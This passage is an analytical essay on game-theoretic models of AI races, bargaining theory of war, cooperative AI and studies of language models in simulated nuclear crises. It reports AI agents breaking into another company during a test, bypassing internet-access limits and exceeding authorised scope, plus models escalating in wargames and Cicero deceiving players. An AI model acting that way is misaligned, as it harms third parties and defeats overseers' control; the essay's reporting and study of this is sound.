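The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged the idea that users are trapped in this way. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she collected cases of communities that had managed shared resources themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones,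 and the fisher assigned to a spot would be there to notice an intruder.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements shared several features. They clearly defined who had the right to use the resource, and their rules suited local conditions. Most users had a say in changing the rules. Users, or people answerable to them, kept watch, and penalties started small. She also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries. Hardin later said that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

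We can't infer from Ostrom's cases how often users succeed, because she chose many of them for having lasted so long. But they do show that collapse is not inevitable when rational people share something. The users changed the game by agreeing on rules and paying for enforcement. Hendrycks cites Jared Diamond's *Collapse* on this subject, and his index has no entry for Ostrom, so students who rely on the chapter will learn more about the problem than about how people have solved it.

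Ostrom's evidence also bears on his point about AI managers. An AI that grabbed as much as possible for its owner would make things no better, but users could instead have AIs do the monitoring, which her successful communities put great effort into. Her cases are less encouraging where users can hide what they take. Villagers can count a neighbour's cows, but states and companies often have much more to hide and can hide it better.

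## Models of the AI race

Hendrycks describes AI races as repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In his account, some companies held back their chatbots for fear of spreading misinformation. The companies that released first switched from cooperating to defecting, and won attention and investment while the others rushed to catch up. The dilemma explains why companies would cut corners but not how far they would go, so he adds two more models, one for companies and one for states.

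### The attrition model and its 33 percent

In a war of attrition, two rivals stay in a contest that harms them both until one gives up. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to explain conflicts between animals. In Hendrycks's version, each company bids the chance of catastrophe it will tolerate, and the highest bidder wins the whole prize, provided the catastrophe doesn't happen. Both companies bear the risk, whoever wins. He compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

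He writes that two companies that understand the state of their competition equally well will race until they have lost a third of the expected value. A company for which catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good would then accept a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. He suggests that companies might accept that much risk of existential catastrophe, because market pressure may make them value winning almost as highly as survival. He calls this a toy model, but the figure is alarming enough to be worth checking.

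He cites two sources for it, the long textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory*, without a page number, and a chapter by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, which supplies the page and the reasoning. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) treats rivalry between great powers as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays, including the losers. He reports that when two rational players compete in such an auction, each typically pays a third of the prize's average value to them. A leader who thought that winning the AI race would be as good as nuclear war would be bad should therefore be willing to accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war in the race.

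That third depends on what the bidders know. Suppose two bidders each value the prize somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each knows only its own value. *All-pay auctions and the economics of lobbying*, an online tutorial, gives a formula by which the two together pay 1/3 on average, so each pays 1/6. That is a third of the prize's average value to each bidder, which is 1/2.

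But if the prize is worth the same to both and both know it, their bids use up its whole value on average, with each paying half, according to the encyclopedia article *All-pay auction*. Dafoe also mentions research on contests for political favours, in which two contestants together use up half of the prize. Krishna and Morgan (1997) found that when bidders' information about the prize is related in a certain way, a war of attrition raises more money than any other sealed-bid auction then known. The one-third figure assumes that the bidders' values are independent, which fits AI companies badly because they read much the same evidence about what advanced AI would be worth.

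A simpler calculation, which neither Hendrycks nor Dafoe gives, also produces one third. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p*. If it happens, a company loses *X*, and if it doesn't, the company has even odds of winning a prize worth *X*. Its expected gain is (1 − *p*)*X*/2 − *pX*, which falls to zero at *p* = 1/3. This is the break-even risk, above which racing is no longer worthwhile, whereas the third in the auction is an average payment. If catastrophe is *k* times as bad as the prize is good, and *n* companies have equal chances of winning, the break-even risk is 1/(*kn* + 1).

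| Catastrophe compared with the prize | Two companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Equally large | 33% | 17% |
| 10 times as large | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 times as large | 0.5% | 0.2% |

So the 33 percent depends heavily on the assumption that a company values winning about as much as survival. This seems doubtful, because the people who run a bankrupt company can find other jobs, whereas extinction is permanent. The two calculations also give conflicting results as more companies join. The break-even risk falls, but the bidders' total payment in the tutorial's auction rises, from 1/3 with two bidders to 2/3 with five.

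The break-even calculation has another weakness, which matters more for the rest of the debate. It assumes that a company that drops out gets zero, which is true only if nobody else builds the dangerous system. If a rival carries on and runs the same risk, the company that quits still expects to lose *pX* and also gives up its chance of the prize, so no risk short of certainty would make it quit. The 33 percent figure is therefore neither a good forecast of the risk at which a company would quit nor a safe upper limit on it.

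Hendrycks also warns that real companies may take more risk than the model implies, because they may misjudge the danger, and competition may favour those that underestimate it. Dafoe adds that each side may see its own conduct as safer than its rival's and respond to imagined recklessness. He repeats an economists' joke that the quickest way to raise $100 is to sell $10 in an all-pay auction, since some bidders always fail to see that all but one of them should stay out. These warnings don't depend on the right percentage, and they are the more useful part of the lesson.

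### The security dilemma

Hendrycks models military races as a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. One state notices that another has better weapons and builds up its own to match. The other responds in the same way. Neither wants war, but the arms race leaves both in more danger. A state that automates its forces with AI can act faster, so its rivals fear that slower human decisions will leave them exposed.

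Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that this spiral is worst when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Much military AI has this problem, since a program that finds weaknesses in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them. Dafoe also points out that the nuclear race had a natural place to slow down, because a state that could already retaliate with hydrogen bombs gained little from its 300th warhead, whereas being ahead in AI may continue to bring benefits.

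Hendrycks argues that a flash war could result when many states face this dilemma. Suppose several states set up AI systems that retaliate without human approval, and each system follows its own country's instructions. If one system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back, the target's system responds to that real strike, and the exchange escalates before anyone can stop it. The name recalls the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading briefly erased about a trillion dollars in share value. The market recovered quickly, but a country hit by nuclear weapons would not.

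A flash war is an accident, so the collective action problem arises earlier, when states decide to automate. Small risks accepted at that stage add up. Suppose five states each accept a 1 percent chance a year of a false alarm that launches weapons. The chance of at least one such launch is about 5 percent in a year and 63 percent over twenty years. Hendrycks doubts that keeping people involved would solve the problem, because if an AI told soldiers to retaliate, safety would depend on their disobeying. In 1983, however, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false, though it would be risky to rely on someone doing the same every time.

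Hendrycks calls the economic counterpart an autonomous economy. Companies replace workers and then managers with AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. Each round of automation makes people more dependent on AI and makes turning back harder, until humans can no longer steer the economy. He models this as a free-rider problem in which every company would prefer to avoid the result, but each is always better off automating.

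The first half of that claim is doubtful. Much of the harm would fall on workers and the public, who aren't players in the game, while the companies might be happy if all of them automated. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, a game in which defecting is dominant and the players also prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. None of the companies in a Deadlock would want an agreement to limit automation, so governments would have to act on behalf of workers and the public.

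### Models of cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was among the first papers to model an AI race mathematically. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its level of safety, and the fastest team wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's level of safety. Teams also differ in enmity, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy with anyone's safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

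Suppose each team knows every team's skill, and the most skilled team leads by a gap *g*. The runner-up can overtake only if its safety level is more than *g* below the leader's. With enmity *e*, this is worth doing whenever the leader's safety is above *g*/*e*, so the leader keeps its safety down to that level. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60 percent. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

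The most surprising result in *Racing to the precipice* is that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to drop nearly all its precautions, while a team that is unsure of its rival's position can't adjust its risks to match.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that openness between states makes only some races more dangerous. States that learn about each other may find that they are close and race harder, or find that they are far apart and relax. The first effect is stronger when a tiny lead decides the race. When a small lead only slightly improves a state's chances, the second effect is stronger and openness makes everyone safer.

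In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, so their teams copy whatever has paid off for others. SAFE teams pay for precautions, while UNSAFE teams skip them and develop *s* times as fast but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. If the final prize is much larger than the profits along the way, teams do better overall when all are SAFE, provided the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But from an even mix of SAFE and UNSAFE teams, safety spreads only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For UNSAFE teams that are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

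When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, teams choose speed although all would gain from safety, so there is a case for regulation. Above 78 percent teams choose safety anyway, while below 33 percent they are better off taking the risk, and fines can do harm. Han and colleagues added rewards and fines to the model in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020). *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises the later results, in which fining all unsafe teams reduces dangerous behaviour in the middle range but holds back useful innovation in the low-risk range. Fining only teams that have broken a voluntary commitment avoids most of this loss of innovation.

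All of this assumes that a disaster ruins only the team that caused it. That assumption fits a product recall or a failed launch. If a disaster also hurt other teams or the public, the range in which risk-taking is better for everyone would shrink, perhaps to nothing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a race of this kind, and its title states the main finding. The payoffs also show how a Deadlock can turn into a dilemma. In a single round, two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get 1, so both do better by racing. But the risk of losing everything builds up over the whole race, where two safe players expect 59 points each and two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, both would do better if both were safe, even though the unsafe choice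 still earns more points in every round.

### Is the race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more qualified conclusion than its title suggests. It models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first.

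Against a cautious rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 1/2 to 1 − *x*. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if this is worth more than the added danger:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and *x* is 30 percent. Accelerating then gains a country 20, so the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if *c* is below 20. If *c* is above 20, mutual caution is also an equilibrium, and the game is a Stag Hunt, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because it will incur *c* either way.

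Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so ordinary profits from AI matter as well. If these profits are higher at the baseline pace, they can keep the countries cooperating even when the single-round game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only while AGI seems unlikely to arrive soon. On this model, an agreement is easier to sustain early on than when both sides think they are close to AGI.

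In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI. Critics of the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, ask whether anyone should want to build it if it might kill everyone. Their case is easiest to see in a model where both sides can pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −*k*. If both pause, each gets 0. If anyone builds, a catastrophe has probability *p*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

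If the rival has paused, building is worth (1 − *p*) − *kp*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *k* is how many times worse catastrophe is than winning is good. This is positive only if *p* is below 1/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, each side would pause if it knew the other had paused but build if it expected the other to build, so the game is a Stag Hunt.

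Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, so the threshold isn't high by their standards. The formula also leaves out how bad losing would be. "If we don't build it, China will" is a reason to build only if China will actually build it.

The model above uses the same chance of catastrophe whether one side builds or both do. If racing makes each side more careless, the game can change again. The table shows three cases in which catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

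| Chance of catastrophe if one builds, if both build | Both pause | You build alone | You pause alone | Both build | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20%, 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 | Stag Hunt |
| 5%, 20% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −1.8 | Chicken |

In the last row, a second competitor adds so much danger that letting the rival win is better than racing against it. Each side would like to be the only one building, so this is a game of Chicken, as in Hendrycks's attrition model. His chapter uses both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma for corporate races, but a player's worst outcome in a Prisoner's Dilemma is being the only one to cooperate, while in Chicken it is that nobody gives way.

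The critics' argument refutes the claim that an AI race must be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't show that a pause is likely. With the Stag Hunt figures in the table, a side should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause too. If the danger were 11 percent, just above the threshold, it would need to be 90 percent sure. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the required likelihood would rise from 44 to 62 percent. Fear of losing to China can't turn this Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can make the players too nervous to cooperate.

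Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 5, the second will build whatever the first does, so the first will build too. Leaders may also value winning more than their citizens do. An older person who expects advanced AI to cure ageing in their lifetime might accept a risk that a younger person wouldn't. If losing to a rival isn't very bad and the danger is small enough, both sides may prefer racing to pausing, which makes the game a Deadlock.

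Recent papers disagree about whether greater danger slows a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit everyone. It finds that a worse catastrophe widens the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational developers deploy AI even though they expect it to leave them worse off.

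Both could be right. In the first two rows of the table, making catastrophe worse lowers the payoffs from pausing alone and from building together by the same amount, so it gives players a reason to pause only if they can pause together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends well-designed legal liability instead, which would deter unsafe deployment by making developers pay for the harm.

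### What turns on the answer

A Prisoner's Dilemma calls for penalties, and mutual checks may be enough to resolve a Stag Hunt. Chicken is harder to resolve than either because the sides want different agreements, and each would rather the other gave way. A side that convincingly commits to building can force its rival to stop, so a government that vows never to slow down may be making a clever move in Chicken. In a Stag Hunt, the same vow would destroy the trust that both sides need.

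Hendrycks treats the security dilemma as a Prisoner's Dilemma when he says that each state does better by escalating. But he also suggests that states may become more willing to accept an international standard if they see others strictly regulating AI at home. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, seeing others cooperate would only make defecting safer. His remedy makes sense if the states are in a Stag Hunt, or if they expect to deal with one another for a long time.

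Different parts of the race may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as Prisoner's Dilemmas, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. This seems more realistic than treating the whole race as one game, since two companies might readily adopt a safety test together that neither would use alone, and still refuse to delay a product.

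### How AI companies behaved in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its systems become more dangerous, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking only as much care as its lead allows. The change fits both a Stag Hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it doesn't show which game Anthropic is playing.

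The tools that AI company employees asked for in "Pacing the Frontier" in July would be useful in either game, since a government could use them to reassure or punish companies.

OpenAI fits the simple models less well, because it slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it said it was pausing other training and use of its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

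A company in a single Prisoner's Dilemma would not have paused if the only danger were to the rest of the world. But OpenAI also faced lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers if its agents attacked somebody else. Its position was closer to that of the UNSAFE teams in Han and colleagues' model, which bear the losses from their own disasters. The pauses are good evidence that companies respond to dangers that threaten their own business. They are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a danger it could pass on to everyone else.

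"We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay Amodei published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Offering to match a rival's restraint is natural in a Stag Hunt, but it is also consistent with playing tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Admitting evaluators was also the least demanding of the three steps, since it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. Within days Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

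If the evaluators confirm that a rival is keeping its safety promises, they provide the assurance that players in a Stag Hunt need to cooperate. But if they also reveal that the rival is only a few weeks behind, Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that they could make the race more dangerous.

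## Why rational parties fight

A race can leave both sides in more danger without ending in a fight. To explain why rivals might fight, Hendrycks turns to bargaining theory, mainly to a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful settlement should leave each better off than fighting.

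Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 in the war whoever wins. Fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. These splits are called the bargaining range. Its width, 20, equals the two sides' combined losses from the war.

Hendrycks introduces the idea with a customer who tripped in a shop and has a 60 percent chance of winning $40,000 in court. A trial would cost each side $10,000, so both gain from any settlement between $14,000 and $34,000. He correctly adds that the owner would rationally go to court if the customer demanded more than $34,000, but this doesn't explain why the customer would demand so much when both could gain from a lower figure. Fearon has the same complaint about most older explanations of war, which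 give reasons why a state might want to fight but not why the two sides can't find a deal. He includes the security dilemma among these, since he thinks it may explain arms races but doesn't by itself explain wars.

The table shows how much room for a deal remains when the example changes.

| Situation | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Left over from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 30 | 20 |
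| War costs each side only 2 | 58 | 38 | 4 |
| A's chance of winning has risen to 90% | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Attacking first adds 15 points to the attacker's chance | 65 | 45 | none (10 short) |
| Each side overrates its own chance by 20 points | 70 | 50 | none (20 short) |

Hendrycks worries that automated armies would make it easier for politicians to go to war, because they would face less anger over lost lives. In the model, reducing the losses from war narrows the bargaining range but doesn't close it as long as war causes some loss. So automation would be dangerous mainly in combination with other problems, because it would leave less room for error. But the model assumes that whoever decides on war bears the losses. A leader who expected to gain personally from a war might prefer it to any settlement.

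### Power shifts

Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 60 to 90 percent. After that, A could get 80 by fighting, so B can expect at most 20 from any later deal, compared with 30 from fighting now. A would gladly promise B 35 to prevent a war, but nothing would hold A to the promise once A was stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. B attacks to avoid the worse deal it would later have to accept, even if A has no plans to attack.

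Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace would save. Here the surplus is 20, so a rise from 60 to 75 percent would leave room for a deal, but a rise to 90 percent does not.

The speed of the shift also matters, because A can compensate B before it happens. Suppose the prize yields 10 a year for ten years. If the shift comes after one year, A can give B all 10 from the first year and credibly promise at most 19 of the remaining 90. B would get 29 in total, which is slightly less than it would get by fighting at once. If the shift comes after two years, A can offer up to 38, which is enough to make peace possible.

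Hendrycks gives the example that if the United States expects China to gain a military advantage, it may doubt that an agreement on AI regulation would hold later. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that such commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Commitment problems seem the most worrying of the textbook's factors, provided that better AI quickly turns into military power. If armies took decades to make use of it, the rising side would have time to compensate its rival.

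The rising side can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A country ahead in AI could share chips or models, although that would also spread any dangerous capabilities.

### First-strike advantages

When attacking first gives an advantage, there is a commitment problem even if the long-term balance of power stays the same. In the table's example, both sides prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which they attack at the same moment. But A could get 65 if it attacked first, and B could get 45 if it did, so neither can trust the other to keep to the split. Repeated dealings don't help if the first attack is fatal. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight.

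Hendrycks also counts lower costs for the attacker as a first-strike advantage. Fearon showed that lower costs narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept but create no commitment problem. If attacking cost 2 instead of 10, A would accept no less than 58 and B no less than 38, which still leaves 4 to bargain over. He also doubted that the advantage of striking first was enough to explain even the First World War. European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

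One of Hendrycks's AI examples is a cyberattack that cripples a rival's infrastructure before the rival can respond. He suggests keeping defence stronger than attack, for instance by building an off-switch into advanced AIs. An off-switch might help against an AI that had escaped control, but in a conflict between states it would be an obvious first target if the enemy could reach it.

Powell adds a cause of war that Hendrycks leaves out, the cost of staying armed. Suppose A and B must each spend 15 on weapons over the years to deter the other, and a war would end that need. Peace leaves them only 70 to share, while they can expect a total of 80 from fighting. A long and expensive AI arms race could lead to war in this way if one side thought it could end the threat for good.

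### Prizes that can't be divided

Hendrycks imagines an AI training system so powerful that whoever controls it will eventually dominate the world. If the parties divided its computing power, each share might be no better than the systems they already have, so it may be rational to fight over the whole.

Fearon was sceptical of explanations based on indivisible prizes because states can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. He mentions Mafia families that drew lots for construction contracts. Powell went further and argued that an indivisible prize is another commitment problem. A lottery that gave A a 60 percent chance of the prize would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more than each expects from war. But the loser could still get something by fighting, so it would have a reason to reject the result.

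The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing disastrous conflict between AI systems, suggests running the lottery on a war simulator that both sides trust. Each side would face the same odds as in a real war, without the destruction. This would be hardest to arrange for the prize that Hendrycks describes, because the loser would be accepting permanent domination and the winner could ignore any promises about how it would use its power.

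### Private information

If A and B each overrate their chance of winning, they may both reject every available deal. War can also follow when they agree on the odds but A doesn't know what war would cost B. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that war would cost B 30 and a 40 percent chance that it would cost B 10. B would accept a demand for 70 in either case. If A demands 90, it gets 90 when B's costs are high and a war worth 50 when they are low. That averages 74, which is more than the certain 70, so a rational A demands 90 and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

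B could tell A its costs, but it would claim that they were low even if they were high, so A has no reason to believe it. Sometimes revealing the truth would also weaken a state's position. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't have explained its confidence without giving away its plans. A state with a secret way into its rival's computers has the same problem, since proving that it has access would help the rival shut it out.

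Hendrycks treats honest mistakes (misinformation) and deliberate deception (disinformation) as separate problems. His AI examples include the difficulty of judging how powerful a new model will be, and Cicero, a Meta system that misled other players in the board game Diplomacy. Separating the two hides an important part of Fearon's argument, which is that honest mistakes persist because each side has something to gain by lying. Without that incentive, rational parties could correct their mistakes by sharing what they know.

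Hendrycks hopes that summits and a better understanding of AI risk will make cooperation easier, and they could if ignorance is the obstacle. But Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Learning that a rival is about to become much stronger could also make war more likely.

### Inequality

Hendrycks's last factor, inequality, lies outside the bargaining model. In the model, a stable balance of power allows for peace even when it is very unequal, and the bargaining range is as wide when A has a 90 percent chance of winning as when it has a 60 percent chance. Hendrycks argues that people fight because they resent having less than others. He expects this to continue even if AI makes everyone rich, because social status will always be scarce.

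His evidence is mostly about crime. For example, people in the US with incomes below $15,000 a year are three times as likely to be victims of violent crime as those with incomes above $75,000. This measures who suffers violence rather than who starts it. It is weak evidence about states, and weaker still for his suggestion that social envy may motivate AIs. An AI trained on human decisions might imitate envy, but researchers would have to test AIs to find out.

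### Could AI agents make better bargains?

Commitment problems arise because the parties can't bind themselves, but software may be able to bind itself. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld discuss Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In the simplest solution, both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Neither player gains by submitting anything else, because the other program would then defect.

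This solution is fragile because programs from different companies will rarely be identical. A more robust program cooperates 1 percent of the time and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, and the 1 percent chance keeps them from simulating each other forever. Conitzer and Oesterheld use payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. With these payoffs, a player who switched to always defecting would average 1.03 instead of 3.

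In the power-shift example, A could hand its future bargaining to a program that never demands more than 65. That would leave B with 35, more than it gets by fighting. But B would need to know that A was running this program and couldn't replace it later. B can't learn that from reading the code, so it would also need some control over A's computers, or a way to inspect them. Modern AI systems are much harder to understand than the short programs in the theory, though B could run a copy to see what it does.

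Conitzer and Oesterheld also discuss disarmament in stages, in which players take turns giving up options, each checking the other's last step before taking its own. An AI agent could do this by adding code that rules out certain moves. If two states could verifiably disable their means of surprise attack in this way, they would weaken the temptation to strike first. But a safe sequence of steps doesn't always exist, and it can be very hard to tell whether one does.

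The power to make binding promises also makes threats more credible. The Effective Altruism Foundation warns of commitment races, in which AI systems or their operators rush to lock in demands before their rivals do, like drivers in Chicken throwing out their steering wheels. If A bound itself to accept nothing below 65 and B bound itself to accept nothing below 45, they would fight even though both knew the odds and the costs. Openness could help a state discover a rival's dangerous commitment in time to stop it, but it could also encourage such commitments, because they work as threats only if the other side can see them.

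AI may therefore help most where the parties want a binding agreement and can inspect each other's machines. It could do the most harm where capabilities grow quickly in secret, because rivals would have less time to arrange compensation and less idea of how much to ask for.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave as leaders or advisers in imaginary crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues reported that most of the models they tested escalated in wargames between invented nations, setting off arms races that in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the US and China.

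Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model it was an accident.

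Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the opponent back down. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. No model made concessions or withdrew, though models under pressure sometimes reduced the level of violence. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. This resembles B's choice to fight before its position worsens, but a handful of games can't show that the model reasoned the same way.

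Every game in the simulation ended with a clear winner, so it also provides little evidence about whether the models could have found a settlement that suited both sides. The models may partly have been imitating how crises unfold in books about nuclear strategy. Payne's results are good evidence that these models don't reliably show restraint in a simulated crisis, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a real war would be.

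*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used many short questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they described the danger. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Most of these answers were threats. GLM threatened nuclear force in 22 percent of its answers, while Gemini, the model most likely to choose nuclear use, chose it in 1.9 percent.

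Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike made three models choose these options more often. There was no correct answer to compare the choices with, and Jensen and colleagues note that differences between countries may be strategically appropriate. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the more immediate concern is that models will influence the advice leaders receive.

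A leader who asked the same model twice might get different advice. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and left some randomness in the models' answers, which probably explains part of the disagreement. But the disagreement is still a problem for the idea that rivals could learn to trust each other's AI by running a copy of it, because the original might choose war even if the copy chose peace in the test.

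## How cooperation can evolve, and what changes when the agents are AIs

Animals cooperate without contracts or readable code. Vampire bats feed blood to hungry companions, and sterile worker ants spend their lives tending a queen's offspring. Biologists explain such behaviour by working out when it would spread through natural selection. Hendrycks uses their explanations to ask when AIs would cooperate, and with whom.

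### Nowak's five rules

In the simplest model, a cooperator gives up an amount *c* so that someone else gains a larger amount *b*. Biologists measure both in fitness, meaning how well a variant spreads compared with others. A defector accepts help but gives none. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, cooperators and defectors receive the same help on average, but only cooperators give anything up. Defectors therefore take over, although a population of cooperators would be better off than a population of defectors.

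Cooperation can spread only if helpers get more than their share of the help. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak described five ways this can happen and gave a condition for each. The last column of the table applies the conditions to a single case, in which the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3.

| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
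|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *b*/*c* > 1/*r* | *r*: relatedness, the chance that two individuals share a gene | *r* above 1/3, so siblings (1/2) qualify and cousins (1/8) don't |
| Direct reciprocity | *b*/*c* > 1/*w* | *w*: the chance that the same two meet again | *w* above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | *b*/*c* > 1/*q* | *q*: the chance of knowing a partner's reputation | *q* above 1/3 |
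| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | *k*: the average number of neighbours | Fewer than three neighbours |
| Group selection | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m* | *n*: the maximum group size; *m*: the number of groups | With 100 groups, fewer than 200 members in each |

The condition for kin selection, known as Hamilton's rule after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, comes from counting copies of a gene. Suppose a gene for helping makes its carrier lose 1 and a relative gain 3, and the relative carries the same gene with probability *r*. The gene's net gain is 3*r* − 1, which is positive when *r* is above 1/3.

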